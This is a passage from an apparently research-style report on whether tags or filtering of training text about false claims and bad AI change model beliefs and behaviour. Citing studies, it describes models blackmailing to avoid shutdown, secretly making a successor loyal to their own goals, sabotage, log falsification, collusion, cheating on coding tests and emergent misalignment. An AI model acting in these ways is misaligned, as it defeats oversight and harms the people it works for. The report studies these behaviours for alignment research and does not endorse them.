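Making the model pretend was the only approach that prevented belief in every group of claims. Slocum and colleagues generated conversations in which the assistant answers based on the false claim. Each conversation began with instructions that set out the false account, stated that it was false and told the assistant to act as if it were true. When they asked the trained model ordinary questions without those instructions, it no longer gave the false answers.

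The same researchers tried other combinations of format and instruction:

| Training text | What they added | Belief when asked normally |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | A notice that the text is false | Lower for egregious claims only |
| Conversations | A notice that the content is false | Lower for egregious claims only |
| Documents | The false account, with an instruction to pretend | None for egregious claims; much lower for the others on one demanding test |
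| Conversations | The false account, with an instruction to pretend | None for any group |

The instruction to pretend prevented belief, and it worked best in a conversation. The conversation format alone wasn't enough, since conversations without any notice implanted claims about as well as documents did, as long as the training covered both the user's and the assistant's words.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the pretend instruction puts the model into a role, so training changes the part of the model that plays such roles and leaves the part that normally answers truthfully unchanged. In their view, a notice at the top of a document doesn't create such a role, so training on the false claim changes how the model normally answers. This is a hypothesis, and they didn't locate the two parts inside the model.

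A simpler possibility is that the instruction to pretend already makes the false answers likely, so the training loss starts low and the model has little left to learn. In a separate test, an assistant with no training on the false claims gave the false answers to direct questions when told to pretend that one of the claims was true. This possibility would also explain why the instruction worked less well on documents, since an assistant learns to follow instructions mainly in conversations.

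If training on pretend conversations mainly changes a role-playing part of the model, the weights should change about as much as in ordinary training, but in different places. If the instruction leaves the model little to learn, the weights should change less. Comparing the two trained models could test these explanations.

It isn't clear which explanation would be better for tagging fiction. Someone who writes or reads a novel is in a sense already pretending, and a model might treat a fiction tag as an instruction to pretend. But a novel is a document, and the pretend instruction worked less well on documents. A model in pretraining also hasn't yet become a truthful assistant, so it may have no separate truthful role to protect.

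### A tag that affects mentions but not belief

Slocum and colleagues also used a tag to address a different problem. A model trained on thousands of documents about one subject tends to bring it up when users haven't asked about it. For example, after training on false claims about the drug Relyvrio, a model could mention it when a user asked only how regulators evaluate treatments for rare neurological diseases.

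With a tag on the synthetic documents, the trained models mentioned the claim much less often in answer to distantly related questions, but when asked about the subject itself, they believed the claim almost as strongly as before. Every synthetic document began with the same short, meaningless tag, which was left out of the loss, as Gao and colleagues had done with web addresses. The ordinary web pages had no tag.

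This result shows how a tag can control one part of a model's default behaviour and not another. The chance that the model states a claim without a tag is

$$p(\text{claim} \mid \text{no tag}) = p(\text{topic} \mid \text{no tag})\; p(\text{claim} \mid \text{topic}, \text{no tag}).$$

For the cakes, the first factor is how often untagged text mentions baking temperatures. The model learns from the 40,000 web pages that it hardly ever does. The second factor is what temperature untagged text gives when the subject comes up. Few if any of the web pages give one, so nothing in this training stops the model from applying the figure in the tagged documents to an untagged question.

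Pretraining differs from this because a full corpus also contains many untagged pages that give 350°F, so the model can learn one answer for tagged text and another for untagged text. The same is true of the moon landings, since reliable text about them is abundant. The risk is greater for claims that appear almost only in tagged text, such as an obscure finding that nobody refuted. For these, the model's answer without the tag depends on whether it has learned to treat claims with that tag as unreliable in general.

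Removing the web pages from the mixture made the model mention the claim more often. Training the model to predict the tag weakened its belief in the claim, especially on questions about the claim's consequences. This was a drawback for the researchers, who were trying to implant beliefs. It might be useful to a developer who wants to prevent them, though the paper gives no reason to think the effect is large.

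### Why the two studies disagree

The most appealing explanation is that a tag works only if the model has learned in training that heeding it lowers the loss. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model trained on thousands of questions for which one source helped and the other misled. Slocum and colleagues put a notice in front of documents about a single claim, and their model trained on no other text in which heeding the notice would have lowered the loss. The weak performance of "is not" supports this explanation, since those words already had a meaning but the finetuning included no examples in which heeding them helped.

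Some evidence goes against the idea that signs of reliability decide what a model believes. By the end of pretraining, Llama had presumably had many chances to learn that text from well-known institutions is more reliable than text from unknown ones. Yet when Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite real, respected people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or none at all, the model's belief in the claims stayed about the same. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered belief somewhat on certain tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Belief depended more on whether the documents supported the claim directly and agreed with one another.

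So a source's track record in natural text may not be enough, or may be too weak to notice in this setting. A sentence that mentions Stanford could come from any kind of text, including satire. A tag that appears only on checked text would be a much clearer signal of reliability.

The amount of text could also explain the difference. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' second stage, the model trained on a single definition of each alias, repeated ten times. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 different documents per claim. They found that a model usually starts to believe a claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. At 10,000, belief is strong for the more plausible claims, while belief in egregious claims keeps growing with more documents.

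Suppose a notice removes three quarters of what the model takes from each document. The 40,000 documents would then have the effect of 10,000, which is still enough to implant a plausible claim but not enough for the full effect on an egregious one. Slocum and colleagues found roughly this pattern. But such a discount can't be the whole explanation. On their most demanding test, in which the model compares a true account with a false one, belief in plausible claims also keeps growing beyond 10,000 documents, so a discount that large should have been visible there.

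A small experiment could check this by adding the notice to sets of 500, 2,000 and 10,000 documents. If the notice works in the smaller sets, tags would still be useful for the many false claims that appear only a few hundred times in a corpus.

The studies also differ in what they count as success. Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for any reliable difference between two tags and found a small one. Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model ended up believing the claim, and on direct questions it scored close to the maximum for plausible claims. Tags could have slightly reduced absorption in both studies without making much practical difference.

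Neither model learned about tags during pretraining. Pythia was already a finished base model and Llama a finished assistant when they were trained on the tags or notices in a short final stage. A model that trains on tagged text from the beginning has far more opportunity to learn how well the tags track the truth, and it learns the tagged and untagged versions of many subjects together. But pretraining also contains far more text whose tags don't match whether it is true.

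A combined experiment would help separate these explanations. Researchers could first finetune a model on a thousand false claims, each in documents that carry a notice, along with other text showing that the claims are false. They would then train it on documents about a new, plausible claim, again with the notice but without any text that contradicts the claim. If the notice now kept the model from believing the claim, it probably failed earlier because it had no track record.

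### Tags and useless text

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) adds some support for learning from consequences, although it concerns knowledge rather than belief. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on invented biographies and calculated how many bits of information the models stored. A birth date in their data has $12 \times 28 \times 200 = 67{,}200$ equally likely values, so storing one takes $\log_2 67{,}200$, or about 16 bits. The birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer together take about 47 bits per person, not counting the name and pronoun.

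Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter with enough training, but about 1 bit when each fact appeared only 100 times. They then mixed in low-value text, seven tokens for each token of useful text. The useful facts still appeared 100 times each, but the models stored only a twentieth as much about them as before. Putting the same special token in front of all the useful text raised this to half the original amount.

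A model with 100 million parameters would therefore store about 100 million bits when trained without the low-value text, 5 million with it, and 50 million with it when the useful text has a tag. At 47 bits per person, that is enough for roughly 2.1 million, 110,000 and 1.1 million people. Nothing in the training stated that the tag marked useful text. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the tag to starting every Wikipedia paragraph with a domain name such as wikipedia.org, and they conclude that a model can learn on its own which sites are rich in knowledge.

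A tag should help less with facts that appear often, because there is much less lost storage for it to restore. The low-value text reduced storage by a factor of only 1.5 when each useful fact appeared 600 times, and 1.3 when it appeared 1,000 times. Both factors are relative to training without such text, with each fact appearing 100 times.

Low-value text isn't the same as false text, though. According to Krasheninnikov and colleagues, a document's usefulness in this experiment depended on how often its subject came up, not on whether its claims agreed with other documents. A popular conspiracy theory comes up often, so it would be useful for a model to store. The study shows that a tag can direct a model's limited capacity towards some text, but it gives no reason to expect the model to doubt the rest.

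It also suggests that if a tag leads the model to devote its capacity to reliable sources, the model may know less about everything else. This hardly matters for popular hoaxes, but it might for a rare one that a moderator wants the model to recognise.

### Fiction that nobody labelled

Fiction may need tags less than false reports do, because models already train on an enormous amount of untagged fiction and seldom mistake it for fact. There is little direct evidence on how they distinguish the two. The closest comes from Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), who studied 21 finished open models in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* but didn't train any of them further on fiction.

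The statements were about places, medicines and the meanings of words. Some came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which refers to the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob. Others used invented names that models were unlikely to have encountered, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Neither kind is true of the real world, but statements of the first kind come from familiar stories.

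In one experiment, Dies and colleagues put 100 statements of one kind into the prompt as if they were true, and then asked the model to judge ordinary true statements. If $B_0$ is the set of true statements that the model accepted before and $B$ is the set that it accepts afterwards, the share it has given up is

$$\rho = \frac{|B_0 \setminus B|}{|B_0|}.$$

The invented statements generally did more damage than the fictional ones. Adding nothing but a list of this nonsense to the prompt often made a model stop accepting more than half of the true statements it had previously accepted. Familiar fiction was also generally less disruptive in a related test on the models' internal activations, in which a classifier learned to count one kind of statement as true.

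The result fits two opposite explanations. Models may keep fiction separate from what they take to be true, so that it can't disturb those beliefs. Or a model may already represent "Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific" much like a fact about a real city, in which case calling it true would change little and so cause little disruption. Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, which is compatible with both explanations.

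Famous fiction is also the easy case, because encyclopedias, reviews and fan sites repeatedly describe Bikini Bottom as fictional, and those pages work much like a tag. An obscure story that appears once in the corpus has no such commentary, so a model would have to infer from the story alone that the events never happened. A fiction tag could help most when the story's wording doesn't make that clear.

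However, the tag could also make the model learn less from accurate text. Every definition in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' second stage was correct, but the model still absorbed those under the unreliable tag less. A model that learned to discount everything under a fiction tag would probably also learn less about Henry VIII from *Wolf Hall*.

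## Do stories about bad AI make models worse, and could tags help?

Tagging stories like *2001* is worthwhile only if such stories make models behave worse. Several trials published in 2026 tested whether they do, and the results depended a good deal on how closely the test resembled the training documents.

### Changing only the text about AI

Tice and colleagues compared 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, which included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to prepare the models for the test's format.

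The ordinary model got the usual mixture of web text. The researchers removed nearly everything about AI from the filtered model's data and replaced it with more of the remaining text. The bad-AI and good-AI models got the usual mixture plus generated documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI has a chance to misbehave and either takes it or doesn't. These documents included research papers, news articles and lectures as well as science fiction and film plots, so the study covers more than stories.

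Tice and colleagues use the test to measure the alignment prior, the mix of good and bad conduct a base model produces when told to act as an AI assistant. The test has 4,174 scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. In one, based on *AI 2027*, the model has to design its successor. It can give the successor the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The bad option always offers something useful for many different goals, such as more resources or a way to avoid being shut down. The model is told in the prompt that it is an AI. Scores are averaged over eight versions of each prompt, half of them with the options in reverse order.

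The researchers based 2,671 of the scenarios on articles, blog posts and podcasts. For each of these, they generated an average of about 2,800 documents about bad AI and 2,800 about good AI. The other 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect carries over to new situations.

The table gives the share of bad choices. The last column is for the same models after post-training, with no instruction about how to behave. In the rows marked "end only", the model first trained on the generated documents after midtraining, when they made up half of an extra billion tokens.

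| Text about AI | Article scenarios, base model | Textbook scenarios, base model | Article scenarios, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual mixture | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Nearly all removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad-AI documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Bad-AI documents, end only | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Good-AI documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Good-AI documents, end only | 1% | 1% | 15% |

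Removing the text about AI lowered the share of bad choices by 14 points on the article scenarios and 18 on the textbook ones. It's tempting to conclude that the stories had taught the ordinary model to misbehave, but a model that guessed every time would score 50%, which isn't far from 45%. If the ordinary model had exactly the same tendencies as the filtered one but guessed on 72% of the article scenarios, it would score

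$$0.72 \times 0.5 + 0.28 \times 0.31 \approx 0.45.$$

A model trained on more text about AI seems unlikely to guess that much more. But the ordinary model had the strongest tendency to favour an option because of its position in the list, which also pulls the score towards 50%, so confusion may explain part of the gap.

The filter also removed much more than stories about bad AI. It flagged any document that contained "HAL 9000" or "Skynet", mentioned OpenAI, used common technical terms, or combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "dangerous". In all, it flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and the documents it removed included a news report about a public discussion of military ethics. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference came from fiction, or even from negative text.

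Bad-AI documents at the end of training raised the share of bad choices to 74%, and to 68% on scenarios with no matching documents. This is stronger evidence, because guessing can't push the share above 50%. A model can evidently learn to choose misconduct from descriptions of other AI systems choosing it.

This training was very concentrated, though, and came just before the test. Real text about AI is scattered across an entire corpus, and much of it is harmless. The model that trained on bad-AI documents throughout is closer to that situation. It did only six points worse than the ordinary model on the article scenarios and no worse on the textbook ones, even though it had trained on about eleven times as many tokens of these documents as the model that got them at the end. Its share of bad choices even fell sharply early in midtraining, while the proportion of bad-AI documents stayed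 the same. The researchers can't explain this drop, and they could afford only one run of each kind, so a six-point difference is weak evidence.

### What remained after post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training. They finetuned the models on 2.15 million conversations and then trained them on about 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. Both sets included safety examples. The good-AI model still made bad choices less often than the ordinary model, 13% of the time compared with 35%. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 9% and 34%.

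Post-training improved the ordinary model but made the good-AI model slightly worse. The researchers think this is because their safety examples dealt mostly with toxic or dangerous requests, while the scenarios tested deception and power-seeking. Because little of the post-training addressed the behavior being tested, the experiment is also a fairly weak test of whether the effects of pretraining last.

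The model trained on bad-AI documents throughout made fewer bad choices after post-training than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues compare this with the finding that some toxic text in pretraining can make toxicity easier to suppress later. But when the bad-AI documents came only at the end, the model still made bad choices 46% of the time after post-training. Stories about bad AI could therefore help or harm the finished assistant, depending on when the model trains on them.

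A comparison with other open models suggests that training on documents about good AI is one of several ways to reduce bad choices. OLMo-2, a model of about the same size from another developer, made bad choices 17% of the time on the article scenarios, and 8% when told to be helpful, honest and harmless. The good-AI model's rates were similar, at 13% and 9%. OLMo-2 differs from that model in too many ways to tell what produced its scores.

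The researchers also tested whether later finetuning on harmless material undid the effects. They trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and each model's behaviour stayed roughly the same. In preliminary runs with far fewer generated documents, the ordinary and bad-AI models had slipped back towards their behaviour before post-training. The later result comes from a larger study, but the difference suggests that whether the effects last depends on details nobody yet understands.

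The good-AI documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on one narrow kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Tice and colleagues finetuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mixture was consistently better than the others. After training on the financial advice, the good-AI model recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

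Training on good-AI documents also slightly reduced general ability. The average score over seven tests fell by two to four points, with larger drops on a few of them.

### Fiction did less than plain description

The good-AI documents in the main trial were mostly short and direct, and each described an AI in a situation much like those in the test. In an appendix, Tice and colleagues instead tried two collections of longer stories, which they added during midtraining to models trained on filtered text.

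One collection contained more than 5,000 pieces of public-domain fiction, rewritten to include a helpful AI. In its version of *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck has a cheerful and loyal AI companion. The other collection had nearly 29,000 stories, set in many places and periods, about a virtuous being whose name was a new special token. The being was often not the main character.

Both collections were much less effective than the direct documents. The researchers suggest this is because most of a story describes scenery, plot and other characters, so the model gets few examples of what the AI does. Models of this size may also be unable to apply an example from a low-stakes story to a scenario about deceiving an auditor. The direct documents also had the advantage of resembling the test.

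This is mildly reassuring about novels like *2001*. If hundreds of millions of tokens of stories about good AI had little effect, stories about bad AI might, for the same reasons, have less effect than essays that plainly predict AI systems will deceive people. This is only a guess, because the study didn't test stories about bad AI separately. If it's right, non-fiction articles on AI risk would need tags most.

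### A larger model and less familiar tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tests whether the effect survives in a more capable model that goes through the kind of training commercial developers use. The model was similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. After standard pretraining, one copy trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good-AI documents (about 340 million tokens), a second trained on the same number of bad-AI documents, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through finetuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems.

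On Tice and colleagues' own scenarios, the copy trained on good-AI documents did best and the one trained on bad-AI documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook scenarios. All three models made far fewer bad choices than the original study's models.

OpenAI then ran seven tests in which the model had to write replies. One used real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, that tended to draw deceptive answers. Another gave the model a chance to remove safety checks from a system it was supposed to make more efficient. In five of the seven tests, the good-AI and bad-AI copies got similar scores. In a test of concern for people's long-term welfare, the copy trained on bad-AI documents did better.

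The copy trained on good-AI documents behaved better, as expected, on only one of the seven tests, a blackmail scenario in which the model faces replacement and can threaten the person responsible. This was also the only test on which the models didn't improve as reinforcement learning went on. It is the closest of the seven to HAL's situation, so the documents did make a difference where it matters most.

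Even so, a model trained on either kind of document behaved at least as well as one trained on neither, including on the blackmail test. OpenAI suggests that any text about AI misconduct might make the subject more salient to the model, so that later training on good behaviour works better. If so, whether the AI in the document behaves well would matter less.

In the last set of tests, the models carried out tasks, some of which offered a chance to falsify a log, collude with another agent or cheat on an impossible coding problem. The copy trained on good-AI documents did best on the tests for log falsification and collusion but worst on checking long documents. On average, the three copies did not differ significantly.

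OpenAI left safety training out of the trial so that nothing else would affect the models' behaviour, but a commercial assistant always gets some, and it could strengthen or erase the effect. The company tried only one collection of documents and one point in training, and 340 million tokens may be too few. Some models may also have behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested, since text about AI safety often describes such tests.

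The lack of safety training makes the agentic result harder to explain. If a model falls back on what it learned from stories whenever post-training hasn't taught it how to behave, a model with no safety training should do so most. Apart from the blackmail test, there was little sign of this. Reinforcement learning on hard problems may have replaced the character the model learned from the documents with habits that help solve problems, or multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what a model does during a long task.

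### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

Anthropic's researchers, who studied misconduct in the company's own models, were more inclined to blame text about bad AI. In test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed an engineer up to 96% of the time to avoid being shut down. Euronews (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil.

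In the more careful technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, the behaviour might have spread from other parts of post-training, or the safety training might have had a gap that left habits from pretraining in place. They now favour the third explanation. Nearly all of the safety training at the time consisted of ordinary conversations, while the blackmail scenario gave the model tools and let it act by itself.

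In support, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage scenario when the AI in it was not named Claude. They think the model took the prompt for the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. When the AI was named Claude, the model presumably drew more on its safety training, though it still misbehaved at a high rate.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI systems before finetuning it on general conversations. Another model had written the stories when asked for ones about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. The stories weren't about blackmail or about tests like the ones used to measure it. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less often than one trained without the stories.

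A larger collection, which combined such stories with documents about the constitution, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account for the public, gives the same figure and also reports that models that started out better behaved kept their lead throughout reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

It's good evidence that stories can improve conduct, but it doesn't prove that science fiction caused the blackmail, because new examples of good behaviour could help no matter where the bad behaviour came from. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have retrained a model without the science fiction, which would test this directly but be very expensive.

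Training on advice was a more efficient remedy than training on stories. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. This cut the average rate of misconduct in three scenarios from 22% to about 1%. Training on examples of the assistant behaving well in near copies of the test cut the rate only to 15% when the assistant didn't also explain its values.

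Some readers of *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, a post that welcomed Anthropic's results, objected to the title because Claude was trained on the documents after pretraining. One also pointed out that the reinforcement learning in the persistence test dealt only with harmlessness. This reader thought Claude had blackmailed people to be helpful, so training for helpfulness or general ability might undo the improvement. OpenAI's trial fits this suspicion, since it used reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and found much less persistence, but the two trials also used different documents and models.

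### How much does pretraining matter?

The AI Futures Project expects post-training to determine most of a model's behaviour. It points to an earlier experiment in which Anthropic trained one copy of Claude on invented documents saying that Claude often cheats on its tasks, and another on documents saying that it never does. The first copy cheated more on a difficult task. But every kind of post-training that addressed behaviour, rather than just the format of answers, greatly reduced the cheating, though a slight increase remained in one condition.

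The project adds that these documents were much more likely than a novel to affect the model, because they came in a concentrated finetuning stage. It also expects the relative influence of post-training to grow further as developers devote a larger share of their computing to it. However, it says it knows of no formal argument linking share of computing to share of influence on a model's values.

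A later OpenAI study, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), supports the view that post-training can shape character broadly. The researchers trained models in realistic scenarios, rewarding beneficial traits. The models behaved better on dozens of tests, including in subjects outside the training, and the improvement persisted when people tried to provoke bad behaviour. If this holds up widely, there will be fewer situations in which a model has only old stories about AI to guide it.

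Pretraining can still matter when post-training comes last and has a large effect. Tice and colleagues' models differed by more than 20 points despite identical post-training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found something similar in *Model Spec Midtraining*, where they trained models on documents about a specification of how the model should behave, then finetuned them for alignment. Two models with the same finetuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed.

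This suggests that the earlier stage affects what a model learns from the later one, rather than competing with it for influence. Any set of training examples fits several general rules. An assistant that refuses to deceive a customer might have learned that deception is wrong, or only that customers complain. Earlier text can affect which rule the model learns from the same examples, and the difference will show mainly in situations the examples didn't cover.

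On present evidence, post-training probably determines how a model behaves in familiar situations, and text from earlier in training has some influence in unfamiliar ones. Nobody has measured how large that influence is in a current commercial model with full safety training. Training on concentrated sets of documents has produced clear effects, but the evidence is still weak that ordinary science fiction makes a finished assistant dangerous.

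### What a "doomy" tag could add

All of these trials changed which text a model trained on, and Tice and colleagues' comparisons left out the tags. The trials therefore do not show whether a model could train on the same text about bad AI, with a tag in front of it, and behave better when no tag is given.

Turner proposed a similar approach in a post on self-fulfilling misalignment. A classifier would mark passages that predict or depict bad AI with a tag such as "doomy", and the developer would then generate text without that tag, much as Korbak and colleagues generated text after their good token. Unlike a fiction or reliability tag, this tag would apply both to HAL's scenes and to a sober article about why an AI might resist being shut down.

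A fiction tag might be counterproductive. The stories that improved the behaviour of Anthropic's models were clearly fictional, so an obviously invented text can change a model's behaviour. If a fiction tag did stop the conduct in stories from affecting the model's default behaviour, it would also block the benefit of good stories. A developer who wants that benefit should tag only the bad conduct, rather than all fiction.

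If the tag worked perfectly, the model would behave by default much like one that had never trained on the tagged text. The filtered model gives a rough estimate of the effect, at least if the developer used the same blocklist to assign the tags. On the article scenarios, the base model's share of bad choices would fall from 45% to 31%. Adding good-AI documents, without filtering or tags, reduced it to 9%.

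The developer could do both. Tice and colleagues also trained a filtered model on the good-AI documents. Before post-training, it made bad choices 4% of the time, five points less than the unfiltered model trained on the same documents. After post-training, it did slightly worse than the unfiltered model, at 16% compared with 13%. If a tag works no better than a filter, tagging would add very little to the benefit of the good-AI documents in this setting.

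But a tag might work better than a filter. The filtered model had almost no examples of how an AI behaves, good or bad. On a personality test with instructions to answer as an AI, it scored higher than the ordinary model on undesirable traits such as manipulativeness, probably because it had learned so little about the role that its answers were closer to random. A tagged model would still learn what misconduct by an AI looks like, which may help it avoid misconduct. The filtered model's result is also a reason to give a tagged model plenty of untagged text about well-behaved AI. If the blocklist tagged nearly every document that mentions AI, an untagged prompt about an AI would resemble almost nothing in the untagged training text.

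Good-AI documents added at the end of training are an even stronger alternative to tags. A base model had already trained on the full range of text about AI without tags, and training it on another billion tokens, half of them from good-AI documents, cut its bad choices to about 1%. This is close to the selected cooldown described earlier in the report, except that the other half of the text was an ordinary sample of the midtraining data. Tags could hardly improve on that result on this test, so any advantage would have to appear elsewhere, perhaps in agentic tasks, after more post-training, or in resistance to emergent misalignment.

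### A new word for the assistant

Alex Cloud, the lead author of the gradient routing paper, suggested a different way to separate the assistant from HAL. The developer would invent a new word for the assistant and use it only in stories that the developer controls. The corpus could still contain every novel and essay about AI, but the new word wouldn't appear in them. After training, the developer would tell the model in the prompt that it is the being with this name, and wouldn't call it an AI.

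This names a character in the text rather than describing the document, so strictly speaking it isn't a tag. But it relies on the same principle, because a model learns all of a word's associations in training. The words "AI assistant" already have many, from HAL to customer-service chatbots.

One detail in Tice and colleagues' results supports the idea. After post-training, the ordinary model made bad choices 35% of the time when the prompt contained only the scenario and instructions for answering, and 41% when the prompt also told it that it was an AI assistant. On the textbook scenarios, the rate rose from 29% to 39%. The filtered model, which had trained on very little text about AI, changed by about one percentage point on each set. Telling the model that it was an AI assistant apparently worsened behaviour only in the model that had trained on what people usually write about AI.

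However, the same sentence had the opposite effect on three open models from other developers. Llama-2's bad choices on the article scenarios, for instance, fell from 44% to 30%. Post-training had presumably given the phrase better associations in these models. Anthropic seems to have done something similar with a name, since Claude behaved better under its own name than under randomly chosen ones. A new word might therefore give a developer a cleaner start, but good post-training can also improve an old word's associations.

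The stories about a being named by a special token are the closest thing to a test of Cloud's suggestion. When Tice and colleagues told the model that it was this being, it made fewer bad choices than the ordinary model. But we can't tell whether the name was responsible, because that model had also trained on filtered text, and filtering alone reduced bad choices. Tice and colleagues also didn't test the name in a model trained on a corpus full of stories about bad AIs like HAL, which is the situation it's meant for.

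Tice has expressed interest in that harder version. In theory, a model could train on unfiltered text about AI and still take on an unrelated character that it clearly distinguishes from HAL 9000 or Sydney, the erratic early persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The model would then keep the knowledge about AI risk that a thorough filter would remove.

The separation might not last in a capable model. Users will call the assistant an AI, and its tasks will involve servers, software updates and replacement by newer versions. Berglund and colleagues' models could sometimes combine a chatbot's description with a separate fact about the company that made it, and larger models were better at using such descriptions. A modern model would probably work out that the being with the unfamiliar name is an AI, and could then apply everything it has learned about AI systems to that being. A reader commenting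 on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* also worried that a well-defined good character might make its opposite easier to bring out.

A fair trial would train every model on the same unfiltered corpus and add the same stories, with the new word in one version and "AI assistant" in the other. The researchers would test each model under both names. If the new word helps only under its own name, the developer would have to make sure every prompt uses it. If it helps no more than "AI assistant" does, the improvement comes from the stories.

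The "doomy" tag would be even cheaper to test. When Tice and colleagues trained an ordinary base model on an extra billion tokens, half of them from bad-AI documents, its bad choices rose from 45% to 74%. This could be repeated with a tag in front of each bad-AI document and no tag on the rest, then the scenarios run without the tag. The closer the result is to 45% rather than 74%, the more the tag has kept the conduct in the documents from becoming the default. Tice and colleagues put the cost of a full training run at about $35,000, and the extra billion tokens equal less than 0.2% of the pretraining and midtraining text, so this should cost well under $1,000. The model would have little time to learn what the tag means, so a failure would be less informative than a success. A second version could introduce the tag earlier, during the 50 billion tokens of midtraining.

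## The objection that tags only move the problem

Suppose the test of the "doomy" tag succeeds, and a model trained on tagged documents about bad AI behaves well when a prompt has no tag. A sceptic could reply that the bad conduct has only moved from the model's default behaviour to its behaviour when the tag is present, where the developer is less likely to come across it.

This objection combines four worries. A prompt without a tag may still resemble the tagged text, and the model may respond as if the tag were there. The behavior remains in the weights, so someone may find a way to bring it out. Somebody has to decide which text gets a tag, and that may be as hard as deciding what to delete. Finally, describing a good character might make its opposite easier to bring out, which some writers call the Waluigi effect.

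Most of the relevant evidence comes from finetuning. Researchers have put tag-like instructions in front of bad examples, finetuned a model on them, then looked for prompts that bring the bad behaviour back.

### Asking for bad behaviour in training

In inoculation prompting, a developer starts with finetuning examples that teach something useful and something unwanted together, such as programs in correct Python that cheat on a test. The developer keeps the replies unchanged but adds an instruction to each prompt asking for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Two 2025 papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the idea at the same time, one by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and the other by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues.

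Tan and colleagues think this works because the line makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model's general habits less. The arithmetic for a single token fits this explanation. If the model assigns probability $p$ to the correct token, each training step pushes that token's logit up in proportion to $1-p$. A line that raises $p$ from 0.01 to 0.9 therefore cuts the push from 0.99 to 0.1. A genre tag could have the same effect, but only after the model has learned what usually follows it.

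In one experiment, Tan and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on school mathematics problems answered in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated requests the same way. When every training prompt included the line "You always speak in Spanish", the finetuned model answered in English, often still in capitals.

Another of their experiments is closer to tagging a corpus. Half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and after ordinary finetuning the model used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. The researchers then put the line about Spanish in front of the Spanish half only. When prompted without the line, the model trained this way reliably answered in French. A developer who tags only the troubling text would want the same result, with the model following the untagged text by default. But the model already understood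 the line about Spanish, while a new tag would have no meaning to it at first.

A tag can acquire a meaning, though. Tan and colleagues first taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. They then finetuned it on capitalised Spanish, with each prompt naming the assistant Bob or Alice. The name Bob limited how much the model picked up the habit of writing in Spanish, about as well as a plain mention of Spanish did, but the name Alice was much less effective against capitals. Tags learned in pretraining might vary just as much in how well they work.

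Inoculation also works on misconduct. Finetuning on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues nearly eliminated this with a single line describing the assistant as malicious, and the models still learned to write insecure code. The same line worked for a dataset about cheating and for one that contained only odd tastes in art and music. On the insecure code, neither an irrelevant string of characters nor a near copy of a successful line that left out the bad behaviour had this effect. However, every example had the same line, so the model had no untagged examples for comparison, whereas a partly tagged corpus would include some.

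Wichers and colleagues tested smaller models on four kinds of unwanted behaviour: cheating on programming tests, relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreeing with users' wrong answers in mathematics, and writing abusive replies on Reddit. In the programming trial, every training example was a program with the visible test's expected answer written into it. With two of the four inoculation lines, the 7-billion-parameter model still wrote correct programs more often after finetuning than before.

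They also found a way to choose the instruction. Instructions that brought out the behaviour more strongly before finetuning usually worked better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they checked. In the fifth, a base model didn't follow the instructions, so they could not measure a correlation. The method can be fragile, since replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in one instruction made it much less effective.

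They also found that adding the line to clean data caused no significant loss of performance on the tasks, although one model became worse at following instructions in general. This suggests that an unnecessary tag does little harm. But their preliminary experiments suggested that inoculation may become less effective as training continues. That is worrying for tags, which would have to keep working through trillions of tokens.

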